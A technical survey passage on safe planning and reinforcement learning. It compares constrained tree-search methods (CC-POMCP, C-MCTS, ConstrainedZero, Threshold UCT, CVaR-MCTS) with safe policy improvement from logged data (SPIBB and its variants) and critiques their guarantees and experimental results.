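Lee and colleagues introduced CC-POMCP, which they believed to be the first tree search algorithm for constrained problems. They designed it for partially observable problems, in which the agent receives noisy observations instead of the true state, but it also works for ordinary MDPs. The search puts a price λ on each unit of cost and maximises

reward − λ · cost

It keeps separate averages for reward and cost. After every simulation, it adjusts the price according to the estimated cost of the action that currently looks best at the root:

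λ ← λ + (step size) · (estimated cost − Δ)

A plan over budget raises the price, and a plan under budget lowers it.

In the two-action example, the risky action scores 10 − λ and the safe one scores 4. The risky action scores higher when λ is below 6 and the safe one when λ is above 6, so λ moves towards 6, where they tie. Since λ alone doesn't determine which tied action to take, CC-POMCP mixes actions with nearly equal scores in the proportions that bring the expected cost to the budget, here half and half.

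With exact values, the target for the penalty weight λ is the value that minimises a convex function, the best penalised value plus λΔ. In the example, this function is 10 − 0.5λ when λ is below 6 and 4 + 0.5λ when it is above 6, so the minimum is 7, at λ = 6, which equals the reward of the best mixture.

For sampled values, Lee and colleagues proved only that λ approaches its optimum as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Their theorem requires the search to start a new tree each time λ changes, but the published algorithm keeps the old one. It also assumes that UCT's error shrinks as log n / n, the 2006 result whose proof has a gap. The simulator only has to return a cost along with its usual output.

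Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on the video game Pong, with each state described by 1,024 bits. A paddle far from the centre of the screen incurred a cost, so a tight budget forced the program to keep the paddle near the middle.

| Budget | Average cost | Average score, CC-POMCP to opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133.00 | 21.0 to 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.88 | 20.7 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 20.7 to 2.8 |
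| 30 | 30.40 | 13.2 to 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.36 | 2.2 to 20.1 |

The search worked despite the huge number of possible states. At budgets of 50 and 100, it used almost exactly the allowed amount. At the tightest budget, it lost badly even though it exceeded the limit by more than a quarter. A finite search therefore does not guarantee that the budget will hold.

The results were different in Rocksample, a puzzle in which a rover crosses a grid, checks rocks with an unreliable sensor and collects the good ones. With a budget of 1, CC-POMCP's average cost was 0.79 on the smallest of four grids, 0.56 on the next, 0.09 on the third and 0.69 on the largest.

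Kurečka and colleagues also object that CC-POMCP ignores the random outcome when it updates the budget, which leads to the expected cost of 0.75 in their example. The pseudocode does compute the new budget from only the action taken and the estimated costs. In the text of their paper, however, Lee and colleagues describe a better rule, which sets the new budget to the expected cost stored at the node for the outcome that occurred. With exact values, that rule would avoid the error.

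### Pruning with a trained cost estimator

Parthasarathy and colleagues criticised CC-POMCP for relying on a fast but inaccurate simulator and for needing many simulations to tune the Lagrange multiplier, which weights cost against reward. They also argued that the algorithm is too cautious because its cost estimates, which are averages over whole simulated runs, vary so much.

C-MCTS plans without a Lagrange multiplier, the weight that penalises cost. Before deployment, it runs searches with various multipliers in a slower, more accurate simulator and uses the results to train a group of neural networks to predict the future cost of each action. Varying the multiplier produces both safe and unsafe runs, so the training data include many states in which the choice of action determines whether the run stays within budget. Each network's training target is the cost of one step plus its own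 prediction of the cost from the next step onward. This target varies less than the total cost of a run.

When the search reaches a leaf, C-MCTS adds the cost incurred on the path to the predicted future cost of each action, and prunes any action whose total exceeds the budget. This resembles shielding, in which a separate component blocks unsafe actions.

If the networks' predictions for an action vary too much, C-MCTS discards them and leaves the action in the tree, whereas SPIBB falls back on the baseline when evidence is lacking. Requiring closer agreement therefore makes C-MCTS less safe. When Parthasarathy and colleagues lowered the permitted standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, the search discarded most predictions and the average cost exceeded the budget.

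On three Rocksample grids of increasing size, C-MCTS earned average rewards of 13.93, 11.0 and 7.14 with 1,024 simulations, while CC-POMCP earned 13.72, 9.83 and 5.26 with about a million. C-MCTS also kept closer to the cost budget and exceeded it in fewer episodes. The simulation counts leave out C-MCTS's training and the extra time its network takes to make predictions. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because one program was in Python and the other in C++.

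The Rocksample results support the charge of excessive caution, but they do not show that noisy cost estimates caused it, because C-MCTS changes both the cost estimator and the search procedure. Parthasarathy and colleagues also suggest that the Lagrange multiplier in CC-POMCP got stuck at a local optimum on the third grid. With exact values, choosing the multiplier is a convex problem with no suboptimal local optima, so errors in the sampled values would have to be responsible.

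One experiment tested CC-POMCP and C-MCTS with a faulty simulator on an 8 × 8 grid, with a cost budget of zero. Wind in the top row pushed the agent down towards unsafe squares with probability 0.3. The planning simulator left out the wind, but C-MCTS had the advantage of training on a better simulator, which gave the wind a probability of 0.25. CC-POMCP often took the windy route and incurred costs, even with a million simulations, while C-MCTS avoided the route and incurred none. In another test, where the training simulator overstated the accuracy of a rover's sensor by up to 32.5%, C-MCTS also exceeded its budget.

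Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that repeated training eventually produces a policy within budget, because every underestimated cost that the agent encounters in the training simulator becomes new training data. Their proof is a sketch and gives no number of simulations or training runs that guarantees the policy will stay within budget. C-MCTS also does not mix actions. In the two-action example, accurate networks would predict a cost of 1 for the risky action, so the search would prune it and earn 4.

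### A learned probability of failure

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) limits the probability that the agent ever fails. This is the same as a cost budget if the first failure has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0. An engineer can then specify a target such as 1% without deciding how much reward to subtract for a crash.

ConstrainedZero is an AlphaZero-style program for partially observable problems. Besides a prior and a value, its neural network predicts the probability of failure, which it learns from complete simulated episodes. If an action fails immediately with probability p and the network predicts a later failure with probability p′, the combined probability is

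p + (1 − p) · p′

The program can also discount the second term. It averages these probabilities in the tree the same way it averages rewards, and applies PUCT only to actions whose average is below a threshold.

The threshold starts at the target Δ₀ and changes during the search. It rises by η(1 − Δ₀) whenever the failure estimate for the action just visited exceeds the current threshold, and otherwise falls by ηΔ₀. With a target of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The program keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest failure estimates among the available actions, so at least one action always qualifies. It selects actions using the larger of the adapted threshold and the original target, so adaptation can only loosen the limit.

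Moss and colleagues nevertheless found that a fixed threshold led to far more failures. They ran 100 episodes of each problem:

| Problem | Target failure rate | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | Learned policy without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a hidden location | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Underground CO₂ storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 6% |

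A likely reason is that when no action meets a fixed threshold, the printed selection formula scores every action zero, so the search cannot prefer the less dangerous ones. The last column shows that the network accounted for most of the safety after training. Search added a little reward in all three problems.

A hundred episodes are too few to confirm a failure rate of 1%. If the true rate were 3%, about one in five sets of 100 episodes would still contain at most one failure. Moss and colleagues also offer no guarantee for a finite search. The rule for adjusting the threshold comes from a statistical method with a long-run guarantee, but they acknowledge that planning with approximate estimates may still miss the target.

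The method needs a simulator that flags failures and is fast enough for many training episodes. Kurečka and colleagues point out that ConstrainedZero chooses actions deterministically and does not track risks already taken, so each new search starts with the full risk target. An agent could therefore accept a 1% risk now while planning to be safe afterwards, then do the same at the next step. Training on complete episodes should reduce this problem, because the network can learn how much risk later decisions usually add.

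### Whole trade-off curves

CC-POMCP weighs cost against reward using a single weight, λ, at a time. Until λ is close to the right value, the search collects data on policies that are too cautious or too risky. Threshold UCT, by Kurečka and colleagues, instead stores a curve at each node that gives the highest achievable reward for each level of expected cost.

The curve consists of straight lines, so the program needs to store only its corners. In the left-right example, the corners, written as (cost, reward), are (0, 4) and (1, 10) for the left state and (0, 4) and (1, 6) for the right. The program combines the states by adding each left corner to each right corner, weighted by probability, and discarding any point that a mixture of others can match or beat. This leaves (0, 4), (0.5, 7) and (1, 8). With a budget of 0.5 the reward is 7, and that corner also shows how to divide the budget,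 with 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

When the budget falls between two corners, the program chooses randomly between the corresponding actions, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the budget. If every action appears to exceed the budget, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost. During the search, it raises the estimated rewards and lowers the estimated costs of rarely tried actions so that it explores them more. If the budget exceeds the highest cost the agent seems able to incur, the program carries the surplus over to later decisions in case its cost estimates are too low.

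Kurečka and colleagues proved that for any margin ε, some number of simulations per decision brings the expected cost within Δ + ε, provided that a policy within budget exists. They do not say how large that number is. Their proof requires the search to visit every history often enough to learn the transition probabilities, and the 35-machine ring has far too many histories for that. A short search may also underestimate costs, because the program initially sets the future cost and reward of every new leaf to zero.

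The simulator does not have to provide transition probabilities, as the program can estimate them from its own samples.

The experiments compared Threshold UCT with CC-POMCP and RAMCP, another method from 2018. RAMCP ignores costs while it builds the tree, then uses linear programming to find the tree's best policy that stays within budget. In the grid tasks, an agent collects gold and tries to avoid traps, which may kill it in one version and only incur a cost in the other. In the Manhattan task, which has about 10²¹ possible states, the agent drives through simulated traffic and decides which maintenance jobs to accept. Kurečka and colleagues ran each configuration 300 times. They counted the configurations whose average cost was within budget, and those for which a statistical test ruled out an expected cost more than 0.05 over budget. The table gives both percentages, in that order, for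 the longest time limit.

| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly traps, small grids | 78%, 87% | 59%, 64% | 69%, 79% |
| Deadly traps, large grids | 76%, 94% | 77%, 94% | 40%, 59% |
| Costly traps, small grids | 96%, 99% | 92%, 97% | 70%, 90% |
| Costly traps, large grids | 81%, 100% | 91%, 100% | 52%, 67% |
| Manhattan | 75%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 25%, 45% |

The first percentage in each cell penalises a planner for using its whole budget, because when the true expected cost is exactly Δ, the average of 300 runs will be above Δ about half the time. The second percentage is fairer because it allows a margin of 0.05, but that margin is a third of the smallest nonzero budget.

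CC-POMCP was too cautious on some problems and unsafe on others. In Manhattan, it did well on safety by refusing almost every job, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much. On small grids with deadly traps, CC-POMCP failed even the more lenient safety test in 36% of configurations.

Kurečka and colleagues attribute CC-POMCP's caution mainly to the slow adjustment of its Lagrange multiplier. This is plausible for the Manhattan tests, where CC-POMCP had time for only about 350 simulations per decision, but less convincing for the Rocksample tests of Parthasarathy and colleagues, where it had a million.

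Threshold UCT's simulations are slower because it updates whole curves. On large grids, it ran about 1,000 simulations in the time CC-POMCP ran 2,600, but it generally earned more reward.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

All these methods limit the average cost, so they allow a policy to be harmless in most runs and disastrous in a few. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a level of 0.9, this is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs.

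The policy that leaves the hospital's records machine down for all 100 steps in 2% of runs meets its average budget of 2. However, its CVaR is 20, because those runs make up a fifth of the worst 10%. In the two-action example, a CVaR limit of 0.5 allows the risky action only 5% of the time, which reduces the best expected reward from 7 to 4.3.

Threshold UCT limits the expected cost and chooses actions from trade-off curves. Zhang and colleagues criticise it for pruning branches whose accumulated cost exceeds a hard cap, which it does not do. Their wider objection, that limiting an average permits rare disasters, does apply to it.

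CVaR-MCTS also adjusts a penalty weight during the search, but applies it to the estimated CVaR. It adds to the estimated cost of rarely tried actions, so they look more dangerous until the search has tested them. Threshold UCT, by contrast, uses optimistic cost estimates.

This is the only one of the five methods that has a stated guarantee for a finite number of simulations. If a node has enough visits and its estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is, with high probability, at most ε above the limit. For CVaR over the worst 10% of runs, with 95% confidence and ε = 0.1 on a cost scale from 0 to 1, the formula requires about 148,000 visits to each node. The guarantee does not ensure that the search will find a policy whose estimated CVaR meets the limit.

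The proof does not establish even this much. It sets the number of samples equal to the horizon, so its last step requires an episode of 148,000 steps, but the experiments used horizons of 20 and 25. It also relies on an inequality for independent samples, although the costs observed at a node change as the search below it improves.

A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin proportional to ε₀/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state and ε₀ is a constant. Zhang and colleagues intend the margin to cover errors in a learned model. But the margin shrinks with every simulated visit, like the prior's influence in PUCT, so it cannot protect against a model that stays wrong. Their lower bound on the probability of meeting the limit is at most 73% when ε₀ = 1, and it gives no guarantee when ε₀ is below about 0.59.

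CVaR is awkward for tree search because the planner cannot calculate it one step at a time. Santos and colleagues note that only the entropic risk measure, which they use in their own cautious planner, can be calculated that way. The ordinary average is a limiting case of this measure. Suppose each of two steps independently incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1. The CVaR of the total cost, at the 0.9 level, is 1.1. Calculating the CVaR at the second step and carrying it back to the first gives 2, as if the two costs always occurred together.

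*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this step-by-step version, called nested CVaR, as its objective. Its algorithms store a distribution of outcomes for each action and use the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues. The paper proves that, for a fixed depth, the error at the root falls as n^(−1/2), apart from the error from approximating the stored distributions. The algorithms maximise the CVaR of the reward and have no separate cost budget.

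Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithms, but not Threshold UCT, in four simulated traffic scenes. On the highway, W-MCTS had an average reward of 0.836 and a CVaR of 0.236, compared with 0.535 and 0.563 for C-MCTS and 0.414 and 0.695 for plain tree search. The ranking was the same in the other scenes. However, the results do not show that the algorithms enforced the CVaR limit, which was 0.2 times the horizon of 20 steps, or 4. If the reported CVaRs are totals, every method, including plain tree search, was far below the limit. If they are averages per step, the limit is 0.2, and every method exceeded it in all four scenes.

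## Improving a baseline policy from logged data, 2015 to 2022

Cost-constrained search needs a simulator. An organisation that has only a log of its baseline policy can use a model estimated from that log, but a planner that optimises only for performance in the model can choose a policy that is worse than the baseline.

### Why rarely tried actions mislead a planner

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.7. Action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 0.5. The baseline nearly always takes A, and the log holds 1,000 records of A and two of B.

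With probability 1/4, both records of B show a payoff of 1. The planner then estimates B's value as 1 and switches to B, which lowers the agent's real average payoff from 0.7 to 0.5. Otherwise, the estimate for B is 0.5 or 0, and the planner keeps A. Only overestimates of B change the policy, so underestimates do not offset the loss they cause. With ten actions like B, the chance that at least one has two recorded payoffs of 1 is 94%. More records of A would not reduce this chance.

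Laroche and colleagues observed this effect on a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where an agent moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline's expected return was 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Optimising in the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but it sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from very large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log still held only one or two records of them. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, the same planner became safe with 100 logged runs.

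### The problem and its robust form

Let ρ(π, M) be the expected discounted total of policy π in the MDP M from the starting state. Write M* for the true MDP and π_b for the baseline. Safe policy improvement asks for an algorithm that computes from the log a policy π satisfying

ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most one log in 20 may lead to a policy that is worse than the baseline by more than 0.1. An algorithm can always meet this condition by returning the baseline, so the difficulty is in improving on the baseline while still meeting the condition.

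Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) works without a model. It estimates a candidate policy's value from the logged runs, weighting each run by how much more likely the candidate is than the baseline to take the same actions. It then relies on a lower confidence bound for that value. Each run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step, so if the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of 15 logged actions, the run gets a weight of 32,768. A few such runs can dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a later result that the amount of data such methods require grows exponentially with the horizon.

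These methods also accept or reject a new policy as a whole. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, wanted to use a new policy in states where the model is accurate and the baseline elsewhere. They start from an error function e(s, a), which bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated next-state probabilities. Let Ξ be the set of all MDPs within these bounds. Their method looks for the policy that maximises

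the minimum, over all M in Ξ, of ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. That policy is therefore no worse than the baseline if the true MDP is in Ξ.

This formulation compares both policies in the same MDP. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the candidate earns 11 or −9, depending on an uncertain transition, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The candidate is better by 1 either way. A test that compared the candidate's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, would reject the candidate.

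The best policy may have to randomise. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first of two possible MDPs and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even finding the worst MDP for a fixed candidate policy is NP-hard, because a single set of transition probabilities determines the values of both the candidate and the baseline. Their practical algorithm assumes that the model has no error for the baseline's own actions. The baseline's value is then a known constant, and the remaining problem can be solved in polynomial time.

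In a test that modelled customers' interactions with a website, this algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples. With so few samples, optimising in the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. But the assumption is strong. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline has some chance of taking each action, the algorithm treats the whole estimated model as exact and reduces to plain optimisation.

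### SPIBB

SPIBB gives up the exact robust optimum in return for a constraint that is easy to enforce. The user chooses a threshold N∧, and the algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. Pairs below the threshold are rarely observed, and for each of them the new policy must satisfy

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s)

SPIBB then runs policy iteration in the estimated model under this constraint:

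1. It computes the Q values of the current policy.
2. In each state, it copies the baseline's probabilities for the rarely observed actions.
3. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest Q.
4. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the second and third steps with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Estimated Q | Rarely observed? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
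|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | No | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | No | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

By these estimates, the baseline is worth 2.6, SPIBB's policy 3.0 and the looser variant's policy 3.2. An unconstrained planner would always take action 4, for an estimated value of 4.0, but that estimate is based on few records.

The looser variant can lower the probability of a rarely observed action but not raise it. Here it drops action 1. It has no safety guarantee, because a few unlucky records can make a good action look bad, but in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments it was both safer and better than the strict version. A sensible baseline tends to favour better actions, so the ones it seldom takes are often poor. When a random policy collected the data, the strict version did slightly better.

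Under this constraint, SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed, since a single well-observed action keeps its own probability. If the baseline always takes the same action in each state, SPIBB cannot improve on it using only the baseline's log, however long that log is. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) met this difficulty in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, and had their deterministic baseline choose an action at random 10% of the time so that the log would cover the alternatives.

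### The guarantee

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy is worse than the baseline by at most

ζ = (4·Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) · log(2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ)) − (estimated improvement)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Vmax is an upper limit on the absolute value of the discounted total. The estimated improvement is the new policy's value in the estimated model minus the baseline's.

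Petrik and colleagues had proved a bound for plain optimisation in the estimated model, but it depends on the largest error over all state-action pairs, so one unvisited pair makes it useless. SPIBB's bound depends instead on the chosen threshold, N∧. Its proof treats a well-observed action, together with any rarely observed actions that the baseline takes straight afterwards, as one long action. Where each long action leads can be estimated directly from at least N∧ records in the log, because the baseline produced them. The proof therefore requires a log that the baseline generated.

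SPIBB takes about as long as ordinary policy iteration and, like it, must process every state. Castellini and colleagues addressed that limit in 2023 with MCTS-SPIBB, a tree search under the same constraint. The amount of data the guarantee requires is a separate problem.

### How the number of states enters

The term 2^|S| comes from the estimate of the next-state probabilities. Consider one pair with n records. The sum of the absolute errors in its probabilities is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. For one particular set, a standard inequality limits the chance of overestimating its probability by e/2 or more to exp(−n·e²/2). There are 2^|S| sets of states, so the chance that the total error reaches e is at most

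2^|S| · exp(−n·e²/2)

The bound must hold for all |S||A| pairs at once, so each pair gets an equal share of δ. A further factor of 2 leaves room for errors in the estimated rewards. Solving for e gives

e = √((2/n) · log(2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ))

In Laroche and colleagues' proof, a model error of e changes the value of a policy by at most 2e·Vmax/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies doubles this. Setting the result equal to ζ, and leaving out the estimated improvement because nobody knows it in advance, gives the threshold

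N∧ = (32·Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · log(2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ)

The logarithm of 2^|S| is |S| · log 2, so the number of visits required for each pair grows linearly with the number of states.

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) distinguish this threshold from a smaller one, with 8 in place of 32. The smaller threshold is enough for plain optimisation in the estimated model if every pair in the MDP meets it. Laroche and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that a factor of 2 in their proof was unnecessary. Removing it would lower SPIBB's threshold to the smaller value.

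The seven-machine SysAdmin ring has 128 states and 8 actions. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 99.3, of which 88.7 comes from the factor 2^128. The table uses γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, with values scaled so that Vmax = 1.

| Machines | States | Visits per pair, if all pairs must qualify | Visits per pair, SPIBB's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 7.9 million | 31.8 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 million | 231 million |
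| 20 | 1.05 million | 58 billion | 233 billion |
| 35 | 34.4 billion | 1.9 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^15 |

Castellini and colleagues' logs for the seven-machine ring had 75,000 observations, or about 73 per state-action pair. Even if all of them had been of a single pair, its count would have been less than a hundredth of the smaller threshold, so SPIBB would have returned the baseline unchanged.

The total data required grows even faster, because the number of pairs also rises. Covering every pair of the 35-machine ring at the smaller threshold would take about 2 × 10^27 observations. SPIBB does not need to cover every pair, but it can improve the policy only where it has enough records.

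Sparse sampling avoids this growth because it averages fresh samples at every node of its tree. A method that learns from a log uses the same records to choose the policy and to estimate its value, so the values being averaged already reflect the sampling errors. SPIBB's proof therefore requires the next-state probabilities to be accurate for every possible value function. If they had to be accurate only for a single value function fixed in advance, the factor 2^|S| would drop out, and the logarithm for the seven-machine ring would fall from 99.3 to 10.6.

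The linear growth comes from this proof and can be avoided with a better one. Wienhöft and colleagues later derived a threshold that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, though it still requires millions of visits per state-action pair. According to *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, exploiting independence between parts of the state may reduce the number of samples by orders of magnitude.

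### What SPIBB does with small thresholds

In practice, researchers treat N∧ as a setting to tune. Laroche and colleagues mostly reported results for values between 5 and 20. On their 25-square grid, with a discount factor of 0.95, N∧ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the loss to about 180. The baseline's expected return is only 0.4, so the limit is too loose to be useful, and the case for SPIBB at these settings rests on experiments.

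The experimental evidence is fairly strong for small problems. Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment on finite MDPs 100,000 times with new logs, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, the looser variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1%. The strict version did almost as well, but fell slightly below the baseline when the threshold was low and the log held only ten episodes.

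They also generated random MDPs with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. With a nearly random baseline, plain optimisation in the estimated model did very well both on average and in the worst runs, while SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB is therefore most useful to an organisation whose existing routine is already good.

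A version of SPIBB with a neural network steered a simulated helicopter. The helicopter's positions and speeds are continuous, so exact states rarely recur, and the program counted nearby states as partial visits. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, did significantly worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB beat the baseline's average with thresholds of 1 or more, and its average over the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem does not cover these approximate counts.

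### Penalising uncertain actions or restricting the policy

Scholl and colleagues divide safe policy improvement algorithms into two groups. One group lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions and then optimises freely. The other, which includes SPIBB, restricts how far the policy may move from the baseline.

RaMDP, a simple method of the first kind, replaces each estimated reward with

R(s, a) − κ / √n(s, a)

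where n(s, a) is the number of records and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with two actions, suppose that both records of B show a payoff of 1. With κ = 0.2, B scores 0.86 and A scores 0.69, so the planner still makes the mistake. With κ = 0.5, B scores 0.65 and A scores 0.68, and the planner keeps A. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 leaves B at the baseline's probability of about 0.2%, however high its estimate is.

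Scholl and colleagues compared penalising and restricting methods over 10,000 trials each on random MDPs and on Wet Chicken. In Wet Chicken, which has 25 states, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The penalising methods had better average results, especially with large logs. The restricting methods generally did better in the worst 1% of trials, particularly when data were scarce. However, on the random MDPs with large logs, DUIPI, a penalising method that estimates the variance of each action's value, also had the best results in the worst 1%.

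A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh an estimate that is too high by chance, and the right size depends on the problem. In Scholl and colleagues' experiments, the best κ was 0.05 on the random MDPs and 2 on Wet Chicken, partly because Wet Chicken has larger rewards. SPIBB's best threshold was 10 on the random MDPs and 7 on Wet Chicken. On Laroche and colleagues' grid, RaMDP worked very well with κ = 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like plain optimisation, and at 0.004 it began to stay where data were plentiful and ignore the goal. Researchers can find such a value by testing many policies in the true environment, but someone with only logged data cannot.

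### Soft-SPIBB and its missing proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since one more record can turn a pair that must not change into one that may change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget for each state:

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over all actions. Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget if the action has few records. If, for illustration, e is 1/√n and ε is 0.1, the policy in the two-action example may move about 14% of the probability from A to B. If B had 100 records instead of two, it could move 76%.

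Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe under some assumptions. The proof for their main algorithms assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly. Under the baseline policy, the expected error at the next state-action pair must be less than 1/γ times the error at the current pair, where γ is the discount factor.

Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in a very simple MDP, where a single action leads from the starting state to one of m final states with equal probability. The records of the starting state are then divided among the m final states. Since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, the average error at the next step is at least √m times as large. With γ = 0.9, the assumption allows a factor of less than 1.11, but two final states give at least 1.41. Scholl and colleagues also tested the random MDPs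 that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and found no log and baseline that satisfied the assumption for every state-action pair at any discount factor above 0.6.

This leaves Soft-SPIBB without its proof, but it still did better than the original SPIBB algorithms in Scholl and colleagues' tests. A variant that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, and also lacks a guarantee, was the best of the restricting methods on both measures.

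They also built a version with a valid proof. It also requires that, in every state, choosing an action with the new policy and then following the baseline look at least as good as following the baseline throughout. The algorithm estimates this from the average totals that followed each action in the log. Because these are values of one fixed policy, the error function contains log(2|S||A|/δ), without the factor 2^|S|. As with Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts, the guarantee depends on the values of an existing policy, which are easier to estimate than those of a policy chosen from the same data. The proof assumes that the totals are independent, which is not true of totals from overlapping stretches of one long run.

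Even this guarantee needs a great deal of data. On Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues allowed a loss of 8 from a baseline that earned 29.5. With that allowance and δ = 0.01, moving all the probability from one action to another takes about 810,000 records of each action. With a million logged steps, the average of the worst 1% of runs was 32.1, or 35.4 with an error function that also uses the variance of the totals. The best possible policy earns 43.1. They left SPIBB out of this test because its threshold was 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair, so it would have returned the baseline unless the log had far more than ten million observations.

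## Tree search under the baseline constraint, 2023

SPIBB computes a policy for every state, including many the agent will never reach. In 2023, Castellini and colleagues replaced its policy iteration with a tree search that plans only for the current state. To their knowledge, the resulting algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, was the first to use Monte Carlo tree search for safe policy improvement.

### Why UCT and SPIBB do not combine directly

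UCT searches for the action with the highest value, but SPIBB requires each rarely observed action to keep exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. Leaving these actions out of the search would break this constraint. If the baseline takes such an action 30% of the time, its probability would drop to zero.

Correcting the probabilities only after an unconstrained search also fails, because the constraint applies to every later decision too. Suppose action A leads to a state with two options. One is well observed and has a return of 0.4. The other is rarely observed, has an estimated return of 1, and has a probability of 10% under the baseline. Action B leads to a certain return of 0.6. An unconstrained search assigns A a value of 1 and selects it. Under the constraint, the agent will take the rarely observed option only 10% of the time, so A is worth 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.46,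 and B is better. In a deeper tree, this overestimate accumulates from level to level.

Tree search also never produces a complete policy to check, whereas SPIBB can calculate its policy's exact value in the estimated model and compare it with the baseline's before anyone uses the policy.

### The algorithm

MCTS-SPIBB first counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log, builds the estimated model and marks the pairs with fewer than N∧ records. It assumes that the reward function is known. It then runs m simulations from the current state. In each state inside the tree, a simulation proceeds as follows:

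1. It adds up the baseline's probabilities for the rarely observed actions. Call the total p.
2. With probability p, it draws one of the rarely observed actions, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.
3. Otherwise, it applies the UCT rule to the well-observed actions.
4. It draws the next state from the estimated model.

When the simulation leaves the tree, it continues with a rollout that uses the same lottery but chooses uniformly among the well-observed actions. It stops when discounting makes further rewards negligible, then updates the averages along its path as in ordinary UCT.

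After the last simulation, the program copies the baseline's probabilities for the rarely observed actions at the root. It assigns the remaining probability, 1 − p, to the well-observed action with the highest average, then samples its action from this distribution.

For example, a node might have four actions with baseline probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, where the first two actions are rarely observed. Here p is 0.5. Of 1,000 simulations that pass through the node, about 300 take action 1 and 200 take action 2. UCT divides the other 500 or so between actions 3 and 4. If the node is the root, the final policy is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0) when action 3 has the higher average and (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.5) when action 4 does.

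The estimates for actions 1 and 2 do not affect the final policy at the root, but they matter lower in the tree. The agent will sometimes take those actions there, so their payoffs contribute to the node value used by the levels above.

### Obeying the constraint and improving on the baseline

The constraint holds after any number of simulations, even one, because the program copies the values 0.3 and 0.2 from the baseline and no estimate can change them. Two searches from the same state may select different best actions, but both policies still obey the constraint.

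Improvement depends on whether the search assigns the free 0.5 to the right action. Suppose the true values of the four actions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 if the agent follows the baseline afterwards.

| Policy at the node | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Search prefers action 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |
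| Search prefers action 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

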